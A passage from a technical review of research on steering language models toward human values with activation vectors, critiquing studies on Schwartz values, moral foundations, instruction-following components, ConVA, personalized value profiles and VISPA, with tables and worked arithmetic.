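Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, study side effects without assuming a circle. They infer from a model's answers which values influence which others, then check whether the resulting graph predicts what else will change when one value changes. The experiment has four steps:

1. Instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B answer questions about 17 values from ValueBench. They answer as 100 invented characters with different jobs and personality types, and once with no character.
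2. For each character, the researchers amplify one sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature a hundredfold and repeat this for 25 features. The features are those most active on the words "your values" in the prompt, so none is chosen to represent a particular value.
3. An algorithm checks which values remain correlated after controlling for the others and draws arrows from causes to effects.
4. The researchers test the graph on new questions and 25 new characters. When one value's score changes, the values downstream of it should change too, and the rest should stay the same.

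For comparison, they had GPT-4o draw a reference graph based on Schwartz's theory and common sense. The table shows how often values actually changed.

| Model and intervention | Predicted to change, model's graph | Predicted to change, reference graph | Predicted to stay, model's graph | Predicted to stay, reference graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, characters | 69% | 51% | 56% | 60% |
| Gemma, SAE features | 57% | 43% | 51% | 53% |
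| Llama, characters | 57% | 45% | 47% | 50% |
| Llama, SAE features | 74% | 49% | 46% | 55% |

The graphs inferred from the models predict better than the reference graph in every row, but about half of the values they predicted would stay the same still changed. For SAE steering in Gemma, values predicted to change did so only 6 percentage points more often than the others.

The test also counts any difference in a score as a change, whatever its size or direction, so it can't show whether compatible values rise together or opposing values move apart.

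Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' value structure differs from that of humans, but the reference graph doesn't represent human values well enough to support this. Schwartz's theory describes which values are compatible, not which cause which, and it doesn't cover most of the 17 items, which include "anxiety disorder" and "social cynicism". In all four tests, the values that GPT-4o's graph marked for change also changed less often than the others. The graph therefore describes these two models poorly, but without human data we can't tell whether it describes people any better.

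The arrows may not represent causal effects. The standard form of the algorithm assumes that no unmeasured factor affects two values at once, but the character a model plays is such a factor. Asking a model to play a nurse could raise both empathy and understanding without either influencing the other.

SAE features have narrower effects than characters. On average, a feature changed about four of the 17 values in both models, while a character changed 14.6 in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama. This could be partly because the features are a weaker intervention. The features' effects were fairly consistent, although about one in five changed answers moved the wrong way. In one consistent case, amplifying a feature in Gemma weakened achievement on two questions. The model's answer changed from no to yes on whether to hang around doing nothing, and from yes to no on whether to continue until everything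 is perfect.

Kang and colleagues propose using the graphs to choose interventions with fewer side effects. The better predictions make this plausible, but the experiment compares only the accuracy of the graphs. It doesn't test whether interventions chosen with a graph have fewer side effects than those chosen without one.

### Moral foundations that rise together

Hu and colleagues measured the side effects of steering moral foundations inside a Llama-3.1 model by adding each foundation's vector at a strength of 2 and recording how the probabilities from their ten-class probe changed. Each vector had the intended effect on its own foundation. The care vector raised the probability of virtuous care by 0.113 and lowered that of the corresponding vice by 0.118. The sanctity vector had a larger effect, raising the probability of its virtue by 0.313 and lowering that of its vice by 0.188.

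The fairness and loyalty vectors raised the probability of virtuous authority, and all five vectors lowered the probability of degradation, the vice of sanctity. Hu and colleagues suggest that fairness and loyalty are closely related in meaning to authority, and that virtue of any kind requires distance from degradation.

The link between loyalty and authority agrees with other evidence that models barely distinguish the two, and the link between fairness and authority agrees with what Yu and colleagues found on Reddit posts. But the probe's mistakes, such as confusing authority with loyalty, could make a side effect appear where there is none or exaggerate a real one.

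A simpler explanation for degradation is that all five vectors contain plain sentiment. Sentences about filth and defilement are very unpleasant, so that sentiment would lower the probability of degradation too.

The probabilities also have to sum to 1, so a change in one class forces changes elsewhere. The sanctity vector raises the probability of sanctity by 0.313, which is 0.125 more than the probability of the corresponding vice falls. The other eight classes must therefore lose 0.125 in total, whether or not they are related to sanctity.

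These are changes in a probe's output, not in the text the model writes. If the researchers applied the probe at the same layer where they added the vector, the result depends only on the starting activation, the vector and the probe's weights. Their story completions could test behaviour if judges rated each one on all five foundations instead of only as virtuous, vicious or neutral.

Hu and colleagues also describe a case where steering towards one foundation could work against another. A scammer steals an elderly woman's life savings, and her son kills the scammer in revenge. The killing could count as loyalty to family and also as a grave violation of care, so steering towards loyalty might make the model more willing to approve of it. They cite such conflicts to explain why adding a fixed moral vector brought only limited safety improvements, but they don't measure how loyalty steering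 affects judgments of the case.

### From moral foundations to Schwartz values and politics

Yu and colleagues tested whether steering a model along a direction from one theory changes its answers to a questionnaire from the other. They subtracted the model's average activation for scenes of authority violations from its average for scenes of care violations. Adding the difference to the model's activations should shift it from authority towards care. People with stronger individualizing concerns, such as care, tend to value universalism and benevolence, while those with stronger binding concerns, such as authority, tend to value tradition and conformity and to be politically conservative.

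The steering layer was chosen using the care and authority scores on the MFQ-2, then kept fixed for the 21-item PVQ and a single question about political views. Unlike the MFQ-2 results, the results on these two measures are therefore not affected by layer tuning. The table shows how many of the 14 models changed in the predicted direction.

| Outcome | Predicted change | Models that matched |
|---|---|---|
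| Universalism | Rise | 11 |
| Benevolence | Rise | 11 |
| Self-transcendence | Rise | 10 |
| Tradition | Fall | 11 |
| Conformity | Fall | 10 |
| Conservation | Fall | 11 |
| Political views | More liberal | 4 |

The six PVQ outcomes match in 64 of 84 cases, or 76 percent. Some of these cases overlap, because self-transcendence is the average of universalism and benevolence, and conservation includes tradition and conformity. Without self-transcendence and conservation, the outcomes match in 43 of 56 cases, or 77 percent.

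Eight models, including all four Llama models, matched on all six outcomes. Centring the PVQ scores can't explain the clearest results. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, universalism and benevolence rose by about 0.36 per unit of ρ, the steering strength as a fraction of activation length. If steering had changed only these two values, centring would have lowered each of the others by about 0.1, but tradition fell by 0.68 and conformity by 1.21.

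Still, the changes are small in absolute terms. At the strongest steering, a ρ of 0.20, conformity in that model fell by about a quarter of a point. Twelve of the 64 matches are changes of less than a hundredth of a point, but a count of correct signs gives them the same weight as the largest effects. Most of the failures come from a few models, and the base version of Mistral-7B changed in the wrong direction on every outcome. Its MFQ-2 scores also barely responded to steering, so a clear effect on the PVQ was unlikely.

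Security belongs to conservation too, but Yu and colleagues don't list it separately. If conservation is the plain average of its three values, then by the published figures security fell in eight models and rose in six. The vector therefore seems to affect respect for custom and rules more consistently than conservation as a whole. That makes sense, because the authority foundation concerns obedience and tradition. The transfer is partly between questions about similar things, so it is less surprising than a link between less closely related parts of the two theories would be.

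Steering did not shift political views in a consistent direction. Four models became more liberal, six became slightly more conservative, and four showed essentially no change. Steering towards care made three of the Llama models describe themselves as slightly more conservative, while lowering their scores for tradition and conformity.

Yu and colleagues suggest that a single question is a noisy measure and that assistant training discourages models from stating political positions. The training could explain why the three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models did not move at all, but not why steering failed in four of the seven base models, which never had it.

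Yu and colleagues nevertheless say in their main text that steering recovers the link between binding foundations and conservatism and reliably changes political ideology. Steering succeeded in only 4 of 14 models, so the evidence doesn't support either claim. The vector also contrasts care only with authority, so even a consistent effect on politics would not have shown that loyalty and sanctity have the same link to conservatism.

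## What the directions encode: values, wording or instruction-following

A vector that raises a value's score may do so by changing something other than the value, such as the model's wording or how readily it follows instructions. Han and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they compare an ordinary and a prompted vector for each value. The two vectors overlap, but the prompted vectors also have a component that is similar across all ten values and seems to relate more to instructions than to any particular value.

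### Ordinary and prompted vectors

Han and colleagues derived both kinds of vector from responses to the same user queries. For the ordinary vectors, which they call intrinsic, the model answered with an empty system prompt (the text that sets up a conversation before the user's message). For the prompted vectors, they used the system prompt to define the value and tell the model to hold it. They took five templates from earlier work and had GPT-4o-mini vary the definitions, which gave 500 prompts per value. They chose one of these prompts at random for each query.

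In the prompted condition, the model is always instructed to express the value, so a response follows the instruction only if it expresses the value. The difference in activations between responses that express the value and those that don't should therefore reflect instruction-following as well as the value. Ordinary responses are generated without this instruction.

To see what each vector contributes on its own, the researchers remove its overlap with the other. If *o* is the ordinary vector and *p* the prompted one, the remainder of the ordinary vector is

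*o*′ = *o* − [(*o* · *p*) / (*p* · *p*)] *p*

Swapping *o* and *p* gives the remainder of the prompted vector, *p*′. Suppose activations had two dimensions, with *o* = (2, 1) and *p* = (2, −1). Then *o* · *p* is 3 and *p* · *p* is 5, so

*o*′ = (2, 1) − 0.6 × (2, −1) = (0.8, 1.6)

and *p*′ = (0.8, −1.6). Each remainder is perpendicular to the other full vector.

Han and colleagues also split the plane containing the two vectors into a shared axis and two unique axes. They use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find the shared axis, which is the direction along which the two vectors jointly extend furthest. In the example it is (1, 0). The unique axes are perpendicular to it, (0, 1) for the ordinary vector and (0, −1) for the prompted one. These two axes are always exact opposites, so moving towards what is unique to prompted expression means moving away from what is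 unique to ordinary expression.

The remainders are easy to confuse with the unique axes, but in the example each remainder still extends 0.8 along the shared axis. If a remainder raises a score, part of the effect may therefore come from what the two vectors have in common.

### Steering with the remainders

The table shows how much each remainder changed the target value's PVQ score in English, on the six-point scale for ratings or the 0-to-10 scale for free text.

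| Model and strength | Format | Ordinary remainder | Prompted remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 | Ratings | +0.23 | +1.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 | Free text | +0.57 | +0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2 | Ratings | +0.26 | +1.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2 | Free text | −0.06 | +0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2 | Ratings | +0.27 | +0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2 | Free text | +0.12 | +0.10 |

On the rating scale, the prompted vectors in Qwen2.5-7B kept about half their effect and the ordinary vectors about an eighth. Han and colleagues conclude that prompted vectors contain additional information, which probably explains why they steer more strongly.

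But the subtraction can turn a modest difference between the full vectors into a large one between the remainders. The full ordinary vector raised the score by 1.86 points and the full prompted vector by 2.44. If the effects of vectors add up, and these two have the lengths and angle of the example, the ordinary remainder should raise the score by 1.86 − 0.6 × 2.44 = 0.40 points and the prompted remainder by 2.44 − 0.6 × 1.86 = 1.32. Both figures are close to the measured ones, although the example's lengths and angle are invented. About two thirds of the 1.32 would come from the shared axis. In Spanish, French and Korean, the prompted remainder raised the score by 0.5 to 0.8 points more than this calculation predicts, so it may well contain something extra in those languages.

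In free text, the two remainders were about equally effective in both Qwen models. Whatever the prompted vectors add in those models seems to matter mostly when the model picks a rating. In Llama, the prompted remainder was still slightly more effective.

### Value words and varied wording

A prompted vector might also work by making the model use the value's name and related words more often. Han and colleagues looked for this by measuring how varied the steered answers to their dilemmas were and by converting the vectors into the words they promote.

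One measure of variety is the share of two-word sequences in the answers that are distinct. In Qwen2.5-7B it was 0.362 with the ordinary vectors and 0.342 with the prompted ones. The answers also differed slightly more in meaning with the ordinary vectors. These differences are small, though most are statistically significant, and both kinds of vector scored 0.298 when the measure was corrected for length. The prompted remainder was far more repetitive, at 0.203, but in the other two models it gave more varied wording than the full prompted vector.

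The ordinary vectors and prompted remainders differ more clearly in the words they promote. For security in Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary vector promotes words such as "support", "health" and "management", while nearly all the top words for the prompted remainder are versions of "security" and "safety", some of them in Chinese. Across the ten values, about 20 percent of the prompted remainders' top words are not English, compared with 2 percent for the ordinary vectors. English vectors also raise PVQ scores in other languages, including Chinese. A vector that promotes the value's name in several languages could do the same, so this transfer doesn't rule out an effect of keywords.

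To test whether the prompts were responsible, the researchers rewrote PVQ items as instructions that describe behaviour without naming the value. For example, the achievement version tells the model that it tends to seek out difficult tasks and set demanding objectives. The table compares vectors from these implicit prompts with vectors from the other two kinds. Its scores come from a separate run, so the first two rows differ from the figures above.

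| Vector | Distinct two-word sequences | Same, corrected for length | Breadth of promoted vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.346 | 0.422 | 0.313 |
| Prompted, naming the value | 0.280 | 0.322 | 0.141 |
| Prompted, implicit | 0.348 | 0.400 | 0.159 |

Removing the value's name from the prompt closed at least half of the gap on every measure of variety in the text, and all of it on distinct two-word sequences. Han and colleagues describe this recovery as slight and conclude that narrow wording is a fundamental property of steering by instruction, but their figures for the text suggest otherwise. The vocabulary that the vectors promote changed little and remained narrow. Keywords in the prompt therefore seem to cause much of the repetition in the answers, but they don't fully explain the vectors' narrow vocabulary.

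Other studies control wording when they build the vectors. Jin and colleagues matched the contexts of their texts. Abootorabi and colleagues ran a paraphrase test, which makes it unlikely that exact phrasing explains why the vectors match the Schwartz circle. The test is weaker evidence against keywords as the explanation, because a paraphrase can keep the word "tradition". It also examined how the vectors are arranged, not how they affect answers.

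### A component common to all ten values

The clearest evidence that prompted vectors contain more than values comes from subtracting each ordinary vector from its prompted counterpart. The ten differences have an average cosine similarity of 0.476, but they should have little in common if prompting only strengthened each value in its own way. Han and colleagues also report that the average of the ten differences accounts for 48 to 68 percent of their variation. This mostly follows from the similarity, since ten vectors of equal length with that average similarity would give about 53 percent.

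The researchers interpret the common component as a general tendency to follow instructions. Adding it also made the models comply with harmful requests more often. Such a tendency could raise PVQ scores without any change in values if the model treats the questionnaire as a role-playing task.

Tests on harmless instructions only partly support this interpretation. In one test, the model had to translate sentences so that a person of unstated gender became a woman or a man. At strength 8, the component raised the share of correct translations from 40 to 45 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 46 to 52 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. At strength 4, it made almost no difference.

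The second test used simple instructions that a program can check, such as including a keyword or keeping to a format. Qwen2.5-7B improved slightly, from 28.5 to 30.4 percent, but Llama-3.1-8B fell from 30.3 to 14.6 percent and Qwen2.5-1.5B from 20.9 to 9.6 percent. Han and colleagues suggest that the component can't give a model skills it lacks. That would explain a lack of improvement, but not why two models got worse. The component may represent a willingness to go along with a request or a role, rather than an ability to carry out instructions accurately. The strong steering may also have damaged these two models.

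A comparison with other researchers' vectors for altruism and forgiveness, which were made from prompts describing a personality, supports the same conclusion. In Qwen2.5-7B, the altruism vector had a cosine similarity of 0.03 with the ordinary power vector and 0.23 with the prompted one. There is no obvious reason for power to resemble altruism, so the increase probably comes from using prompts to make both vectors. The vectors still carry information about the value, since benevolence was closer to altruism than power was, at 0.31 for the ordinary vector and 0.42 for the prompted one.

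### Value neurons

Han and colleagues also traced the vectors to individual neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. They projected each neuron's vector onto the plane that contains a value's ordinary and prompted vectors. They kept the 15 percent of neurons with the longest projections and assigned a neuron to the shared axis or a unique axis if its projection lay within 30 degrees of that axis.

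Shared neurons outnumbered each of the other two groups at every cutoff tested. Each group covers an equal slice of the plane, so neurons pointing in random directions would have split evenly among the groups. Amplifying the shared neurons in Qwen2.5-7B sevenfold raised English PVQ scores by 1.28 points, compared with 0.66 for neurons unique to the prompted vector and 0.03 for those unique to the ordinary vector. If the researchers amplified every neuron in each group, part of the shared neurons' larger effect comes from their greater number. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the three groups had nearly the same effect.

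The neurons' meanings are less clear. GPT-4o-mini described each selected neuron from the passages that activated it most, and only 5 to 9 percent had an identifiable connection to a value. Some of the descriptions make sense. A neuron unique to the prompted security vector responds to danger and threats, and a shared neuron for hedonism responds to food preparation. But the shared neurons listed for achievement include one for percentages and legal codes, and the same three shared neurons are listed for both conformity and power. The results are therefore good evidence that the two vectors use some of the same neurons, but only weakly support the claim that those neurons represent values.

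### Subject, approval and severity

In their main tests, Yu and colleagues use vectors that represent a moral subject, such as care, and not necessarily approval of it. They explain that such a vector encodes the presence of a foundation but doesn't determine whether the model expresses individualizing or binding values, so they used the difference between care and authority to test Schwartz values.

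Their explanation also makes the MFQ-2 results harder to interpret. If steering makes suffering more prominent in the model's activations, the model may agree more with a statement about compassion just because the subject matches. Researchers could check this by adding statements that reject the foundation, such as "Other people's suffering is none of my concern". A vector that encodes the subject might raise agreement with both kinds of statement, while one that encodes approval should raise agreement with statements that endorse the foundation and lower it for those that reject it.

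Han and colleagues use a contrast that is closer to approval. GPT-4o-mini rated responses on five levels from "strongly opposes" to "strongly aligns", so responses that don't express a value can either oppose it or have nothing to do with it. In their printed example for achievement, the user asks how to stop measuring self-worth by productivity, and the response argues against the habit. Hu and colleagues contrast virtue with vice, which is even closer to approval.

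Tone could affect the loyalty vector as well as the authority vector. Yu and colleagues' loyalty scenes average +0.21 on VADER, a program that uses a list of rated words to score how pleasant a text is from −1 to 1, compared with +0.01 for the convention scenes. The loyalty scenes score higher even though they depict disloyalty, so VADER's scores may not reflect the tone of a scene whose individual words are pleasant.

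The scenes may also differ in severity. Yu and colleagues had 39 people rate how wrong the acts were on a five-point scale. The psychologists' scenes averaged 3.45 and the model-written ones 3.31, a negligible difference according to an equivalence test. This supports using model-written scenes, but it doesn't compare moral violations with breaches of convention. People usually judge breaches of convention less harshly, so every foundation vector may partly represent how serious the wrongdoing is. Matching the scenes on rating, length and tone would remove most of this difference.

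### Labels from language models

In the study by Han and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini wrote the varied definitions in the prompts, labelled the responses and judged the dilemma test. The three people who checked its labels agreed well with one another (a kappa of 0.75) and with GPT-4o-mini, so the labels are unlikely to be idiosyncratic. But the people and GPT-4o-mini could still all have relied on obvious value words.

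Yu and colleagues also had people check GPT-5.1's descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, but only for features that GPT-5.1 had assigned to a moral foundation. If GPT-5.1 wrongly labelled a loyalty feature as non-moral, nobody would have checked it. This is another possible reason they found no confident loyalty features. Checking a random sample of the features labelled non-moral would show how often GPT-5.1 makes this mistake.

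### When a single direction fails

Even with clean texts and accurate labels, one direction may represent a behaviour poorly. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied this with 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, such as whether it would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. For each set, Braun ran 250 questions through Llama-2-7B-Chat twice, once with each answer filled in, and averaged each question's difference in activations to get a difference-in-means vector. Braun then tested the vector on 500 other questions.

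Steering worked much better for some behaviours than for others, and on some questions it had the opposite of the intended effect. Braun found two properties of the training activations that predict how reliable a steering vector will be.

The first is how closely the individual differences agree with their average. Suppose two questions give the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their average is (2, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with it. If the differences are instead (2, 6) and (2, −6), the average is still (2, 0), but the similarity falls to 0.32. The steering vector is the same in both cases, but in the second it poorly approximates the difference for either question.

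The second is how well the two sets of activations separate along the steering vector. Even if their averages are far apart, the sets can overlap when the activations within each are widely scattered. A linear probe may still separate them well in another direction, so high probe accuracy, such as Han and colleagues report, doesn't guarantee that the difference in means will steer reliably.

Braun attributes the failures to behaviours that the model doesn't represent along a single straight line. The evidence is a correlation across datasets in one older model, and none of the datasets was designed around Schwartz values or moral foundations. Researchers could still easily test for the same correlation in value vectors. Hu and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both use paired texts, so they could calculate the agreement between pairs for each value and see whether low agreement predicts poor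 steering.

Average scores can also hide failures on individual items. If steering raised 80 percent of a value's items by one point and lowered the rest by one point, the average would rise by 0.6, just as it would if every item rose by 0.6. Reporting the share of items that move the wrong way would distinguish the two cases.

Braun also compared seven ways of wording the training prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well, so a successful vector's exact direction depends partly on how researchers prompted the model.

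### Missing controls

Neither of the two main studies includes random vectors of matching length in its main steering tests, where they would be most useful, so it is unclear how much any disturbance of that size would move the scores. Both studies do use random vectors elsewhere. Han and colleagues use random directions as a baseline for the Schwartz circle, and Yu and colleagues use a random baseline to check that SAE features resemble the foundation vectors more than expected by chance.

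The simplest random vector would be a weak control, because it might point mostly along dimensions that the model hardly uses. A better control would use the same responses with shuffled labels. Researchers would repeatedly split the responses into two random groups and subtract one group's average activation from the other's. The two averages would be nearly equal, so each resulting vector would need rescaling to the length of the real one. If the real vector raised the target value far more than almost all of the shuffled ones, general disturbance to the model could not explain the result.

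To separate values from compliance, which shuffling wouldn't do, researchers could remove the common component from each prompted vector and repeat the PVQ, or steer with the common component alone and see whether the scores for all ten values rise. They could also steer with a vector from an instruction unrelated to values, such as a request for formal language. If that vector raised PVQ scores nearly as much as the value vectors do, much of the apparent change in values would come from the model's response to being instructed.

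## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Steering can move a model towards chosen values, but in the most direct comparison a good prompt did this slightly better and damaged the model's reasoning less. Fine-tuning combined with a prompt worked best. Steering's clearest advantage is that it can maintain a value even when the model is prompted to express the opposite.

### When ConVA intervenes, and how far

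Steering at a fixed strength changes every activation by the same amount, whether or not the text concerns the value. Jin and colleagues designed their method, ConVA, to intervene only where necessary. It makes two checks:

1. A separate value detector scores how relevant the user's question is to the value. If the score is below a threshold, the gate stays closed and the model runs unchanged.
2. At each steered layer, the linear probe that supplied the value direction estimates the probability that an activation expresses the value. If this already reaches a target *P*₀, ConVA leaves the activation alone.

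Otherwise, ConVA adds ε*v*, where *v* is the value direction and

ε = [ln(*P*₀ / (1 − *P*₀)) − (*w* · *h* + *b*)] / ‖*w*‖

The logarithm is the raw probe score that corresponds to the target probability, and *w* · *h* + *b* is the activation's current score. Subtracting the current score from the target score and dividing by the norm of *w* gives the distance to move the activation along *v*.

Suppose the target is 0.9, which corresponds to a raw score of 2.2, and the weights have length 2. An activation with a raw score of 0.2 needs a push of (2.2 − 0.2) / 2 = 1, and one with a raw score of −1.8 needs a push of 2.

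ConVA makes the smallest change to the activations that satisfies the probe, which may be more or less than the answer requires. It repeats this change at every token and at most of the layers where the probe is more than 90 percent accurate, so the total change can be large. It skips the last five layers, where steering tends to make the text less fluent.

Without steering, Llama-2-7b-chat answered 47.6 percent of questions correctly on four MMLU subjects. Ungated steering reduced this to 27.2 percent, barely above chance, and adding the gate brought it back to 45.5 percent. The gate preserves general ability by switching the steering off, so it doesn't help on questions about values, where the steering stays on. For those questions, Jin and colleagues measured whether answers favoured the value and were grammatical, but a badly reasoned answer can pass both tests.

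### ConVA against simpler methods

To measure success, Jin and colleagues asked 100 questions for each of the ten Schwartz values. Each question offered a choice between an action that fits the value and one that does not, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer favoured the value. On Llama-2-7b-chat, ConVA's success rate was on average 29.6 percent higher in relative terms, and at least 97 percent of its answers were fluent for every value. ConVA also did better than the other methods for most values on newer Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Power was among the hardest values to control with ConVA and with the other methods.

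Three people also rated 100 answers from each of three methods. The table gives the range across the three raters.

| Method | Favoured the value | Fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 30–43% | 99–100% |
| Difference in means (CAA) | 47–52% | 85–86% |
| ConVA | 79–87% | 99–100% |

CAA's lower fluency includes plain misspellings, such as "holays" for "holidays".

ConVA's advantage over prompting is large, but the prompt was weak. It contained a statement that the model had "a high level of" the value, a definition of the value and the question, but no request for a decision. Llama-2-7b-chat often responds to such questions with a list of pros and cons. One printed answer breaks off just before the list begins, so GPT-4o had no recommendation to judge. Part of ConVA's advantage may therefore come from making the model take a side.

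Fine-tuning did even worse in this comparison, with an average success rate 70.3 percent below ConVA's. However, the researchers used different datasets for fine-tuning and for the value directions, so the result reflects the data as well as the method.

In ConVA's most distinctive result, Jin and colleagues told the model to play someone who violates the target value, and ConVA succeeded about as often as it did without that prompt. This may be because ConVA's formula, unlike a fixed vector, pushes harder when the prompt lowers the probe's score, as in the example where the score fell to −1.8.

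ConVA was slightly more effective with a supportive prompt than with a hostile one. The test covered only role-playing instructions on one older model, so it doesn't show how well ConVA would work if a user disguised the topic of a question to keep the gate closed.

### Matching a person's value profile

People hold many values at once, and which ones matter depends on the situation. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tested whether a model's advice can reflect an individual's priorities. They collected PVQ answers from a representative sample of 959 Americans and picked 152 profiles that differed as much as possible, with eight profiles for each of the 19 possible top-scoring values.

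For each request for advice, a language model scores every value as irrelevant (0), partly relevant (0.5) or central (1). The system multiplies each score by the user's centred PVQ score for that value and keeps the two values with the highest products. Suppose a user scores +1.5 on hedonism, +1.2 on achievement, +0.8 on self-direction and −0.5 on benevolence, and asks about a job abroad. If hedonism is irrelevant and the other three are central, the products are 0, 1.2, 0.8 and −0.5, so the system selects achievement and self-direction.

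The researchers then compared three ways of expressing the selected values:

- **Targeted prompting** names and defines the two values, and also names up to two relevant values that the user ranks low.
- **Steering** adds the two value directions in the middle and later layers.
- **LoRA-DPO** is a form of fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains them to favour responses that express the value over responses that don't.

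The methods were tested on 132 dilemmas, written by language models, in which two values conflict. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each response expressed the relevant values. The match in the table is the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's profile. Logic is a rating from 1 to 5 of how well the reasons support the recommendation.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B match | Llama-3.1-8B logic | Qwen3-8B match | Qwen3-8B logic |
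|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.13 | 4.00 | 0.10 | 4.07 |
| Whole profile in the prompt | 0.29 | 3.64 | 0.40 | 2.90 |
| Targeted prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 | 0.54 | 3.49 |
| Steering | 0.34 | 3.46 | 0.34 | 3.24 |
| LoRA-DPO | 0.38 | 3.70 | 0.25 | 3.98 |
| Steering and targeted prompt | 0.48 | 3.16 | 0.54 | 2.74 |
| LoRA-DPO and targeted prompt | 0.52 | 3.41 | 0.59 | 3.30 |

Targeted prompting beat steering on both measures in both models. Adding steering to the prompt improved the match by 0.11 in Llama but had almost no effect on it in Qwen, where the logic score fell by about three quarters of a point. Fine-tuning with the prompt beat steering with the prompt on every measure.

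This test put steering at some disadvantage. Poole and Jahanbakhsh did not tune steering as carefully for Qwen as for Llama. They also built the value directions from short responses but fine-tuned on longer ones, because short training examples had made the fine-tuned models' advice too brief. Better vectors might therefore narrow the gap.

The researchers suspect that the logic judge penalizes some values rather than poor reasoning, because it gave the lowest scores to advice based on values such as achievement and power. People did rate the responses from fine-tuning with the prompt at 3.88, compared with the judge's 3.41. But nobody rated the steered responses, and one printed example suggests that their reasoning really is flawed. The response recommends that a photographer accept a residency after warning that "staying with the residency" could mean missing the chance to create something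 great.

A better match does not mean users would prefer the advice. In a separate check of targeted prompting, people rated the selected values only 0.19 points higher on a six-point scale in the prompted responses than in ordinary ones. The correlation can rise a lot when small changes reorder the values.

All the methods worked better for some users than for others. With steering and the prompt together, the match in Llama was 0.57 for people who put protecting nature first but 0.34 for those who put dominance first. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed a similar gap with prompting alone, so steering isn't the only cause. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the models' default tendency to give kind and cautious advice makes self-enhancement harder to express.

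### Adding vectors together

Poole and Jahanbakhsh steer towards two values by adding both vectors, which works less well if the values conflict. For two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of *c*, adding both raises the score along each by 1 + *c*, which is 1.5 if *c* is 0.5 but only 0.5 if *c* is −0.5.

Steering more values at once makes the problem worse. Adding six perpendicular vectors of length 1 moves the activation by √6, or about 2.4, which may damage the text. Averaging them moves it by about 0.4 but raises each score only a sixth as much. *SYNC* (2026) describes the risk of large displacements from adding vectors. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that averaging vectors of equal length seems to work best, although steering still becomes weaker and the text less coherent as more traits are added. Poole and Jahanbakhsh stopped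 at two values for similar reasons, and Jin and colleagues left combinations to future work after unpromising early tests.

Fine-tuned models can also interfere with each other when merged. *VC-Soup* (2026) merges models each fine-tuned for a different value, and attributes its success to training that makes their weight changes more alike.

Hu and colleagues vary the weights of the vectors instead, because fixed moral vectors can conflict, as loyalty and care do over the son's revenge on the scammer. Their method, adaptive moral fusion, uses a probe to estimate the probability *P* that a text expresses the vice of each foundation, and gives that foundation's vector the weight

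α = λ × max(0, *P* − 0.2)

where λ sets the overall strength. If the probe gives 0.6 for the vice of care and 0.1 for the vice of loyalty, the care vector gets a weight of 0.4λ and the loyalty vector gets none. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method reduced successful attacks on the HarmBench safety test to 19.66 percent and wrongful refusals on the XSTest benchmark to 2 percent. The threshold of 0.2 was also the one that gave the best results on these two benchmarks, so performance on new requests may be somewhat worse.

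This approach depends on the probe detecting the violation. If the probe classified the revenge as virtuous loyalty and did not detect the harm, no vector would correct the model. The method also responds to wrongdoing in a text, so it suits refusing harmful requests better than giving a model a particular person's priorities.

### One steered comment per value

*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also avoids conflicts between vectors. Instead of adding them, it steers a model towards one value at a time and combines the resulting texts. The aim is pluralism, which can mean covering several reasonable views in one answer, answering from a requested viewpoint, or reproducing the spread of opinion in a population.

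VISPA has a pool of 31 values, including Schwartz's ten, cultural dimensions such as individualism, and moral theories such as utilitarianism. A classifier selects the six most relevant to a question. A steered Llama model writes a comment for each, and a second, unsteered model uses the comments to produce the final answer.

The table shows results on VITAL, a benchmark of health questions. Coverage is the percentage of relevant values that appear in an answer. The last two columns show accuracy at judging whether a value supports or opposes an action. Ethos is an earlier method that prompts a model to answer as several personas.

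| Final model | Coverage, plain prompt | Coverage, Ethos | Coverage, VISPA | Accuracy, plain prompt | Accuracy, VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.8 | 23.1 | 35.9 | 34.3 | 49.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 19.4 | 22.3 | 35.3 | 19.8 | 41.5 |
| Gemma-7B | 38.6 | 30.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 | 50.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18.9 | 25.4 | 30.7 | 67.7 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4 | 44.3 | 36.5 | 66.7 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.3 | 42.7 | 37.9 | 72.1 | 63.9 |

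VISPA covers more values than a plain prompt in all six models, but Ethos, which only uses prompts, covers more than VISPA in both Qwen models. VISPA raises accuracy most in the two Llama-2 models and lowers it in the three models that already do well with a plain prompt, perhaps because the steered comments distract them. On a general benchmark, VISPA's answers match the spread of human opinion better than those of Ethos. For Llama-2-13B, the distance from human opinion is 0.23 with VISPA and 0.38 with Ethos.

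The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of steering because it lacks a comparison in which an unsteered model writes six comments in response to six prompts, one per value, and passes them to the same final model. VISPA's gains might therefore come from writing several comments before answering. The wording of the question also affects accuracy. In a version with only Schwartz's ten values, rewording the question while keeping the same steering raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 48.7 to 61.7 percent.

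### Cost and access

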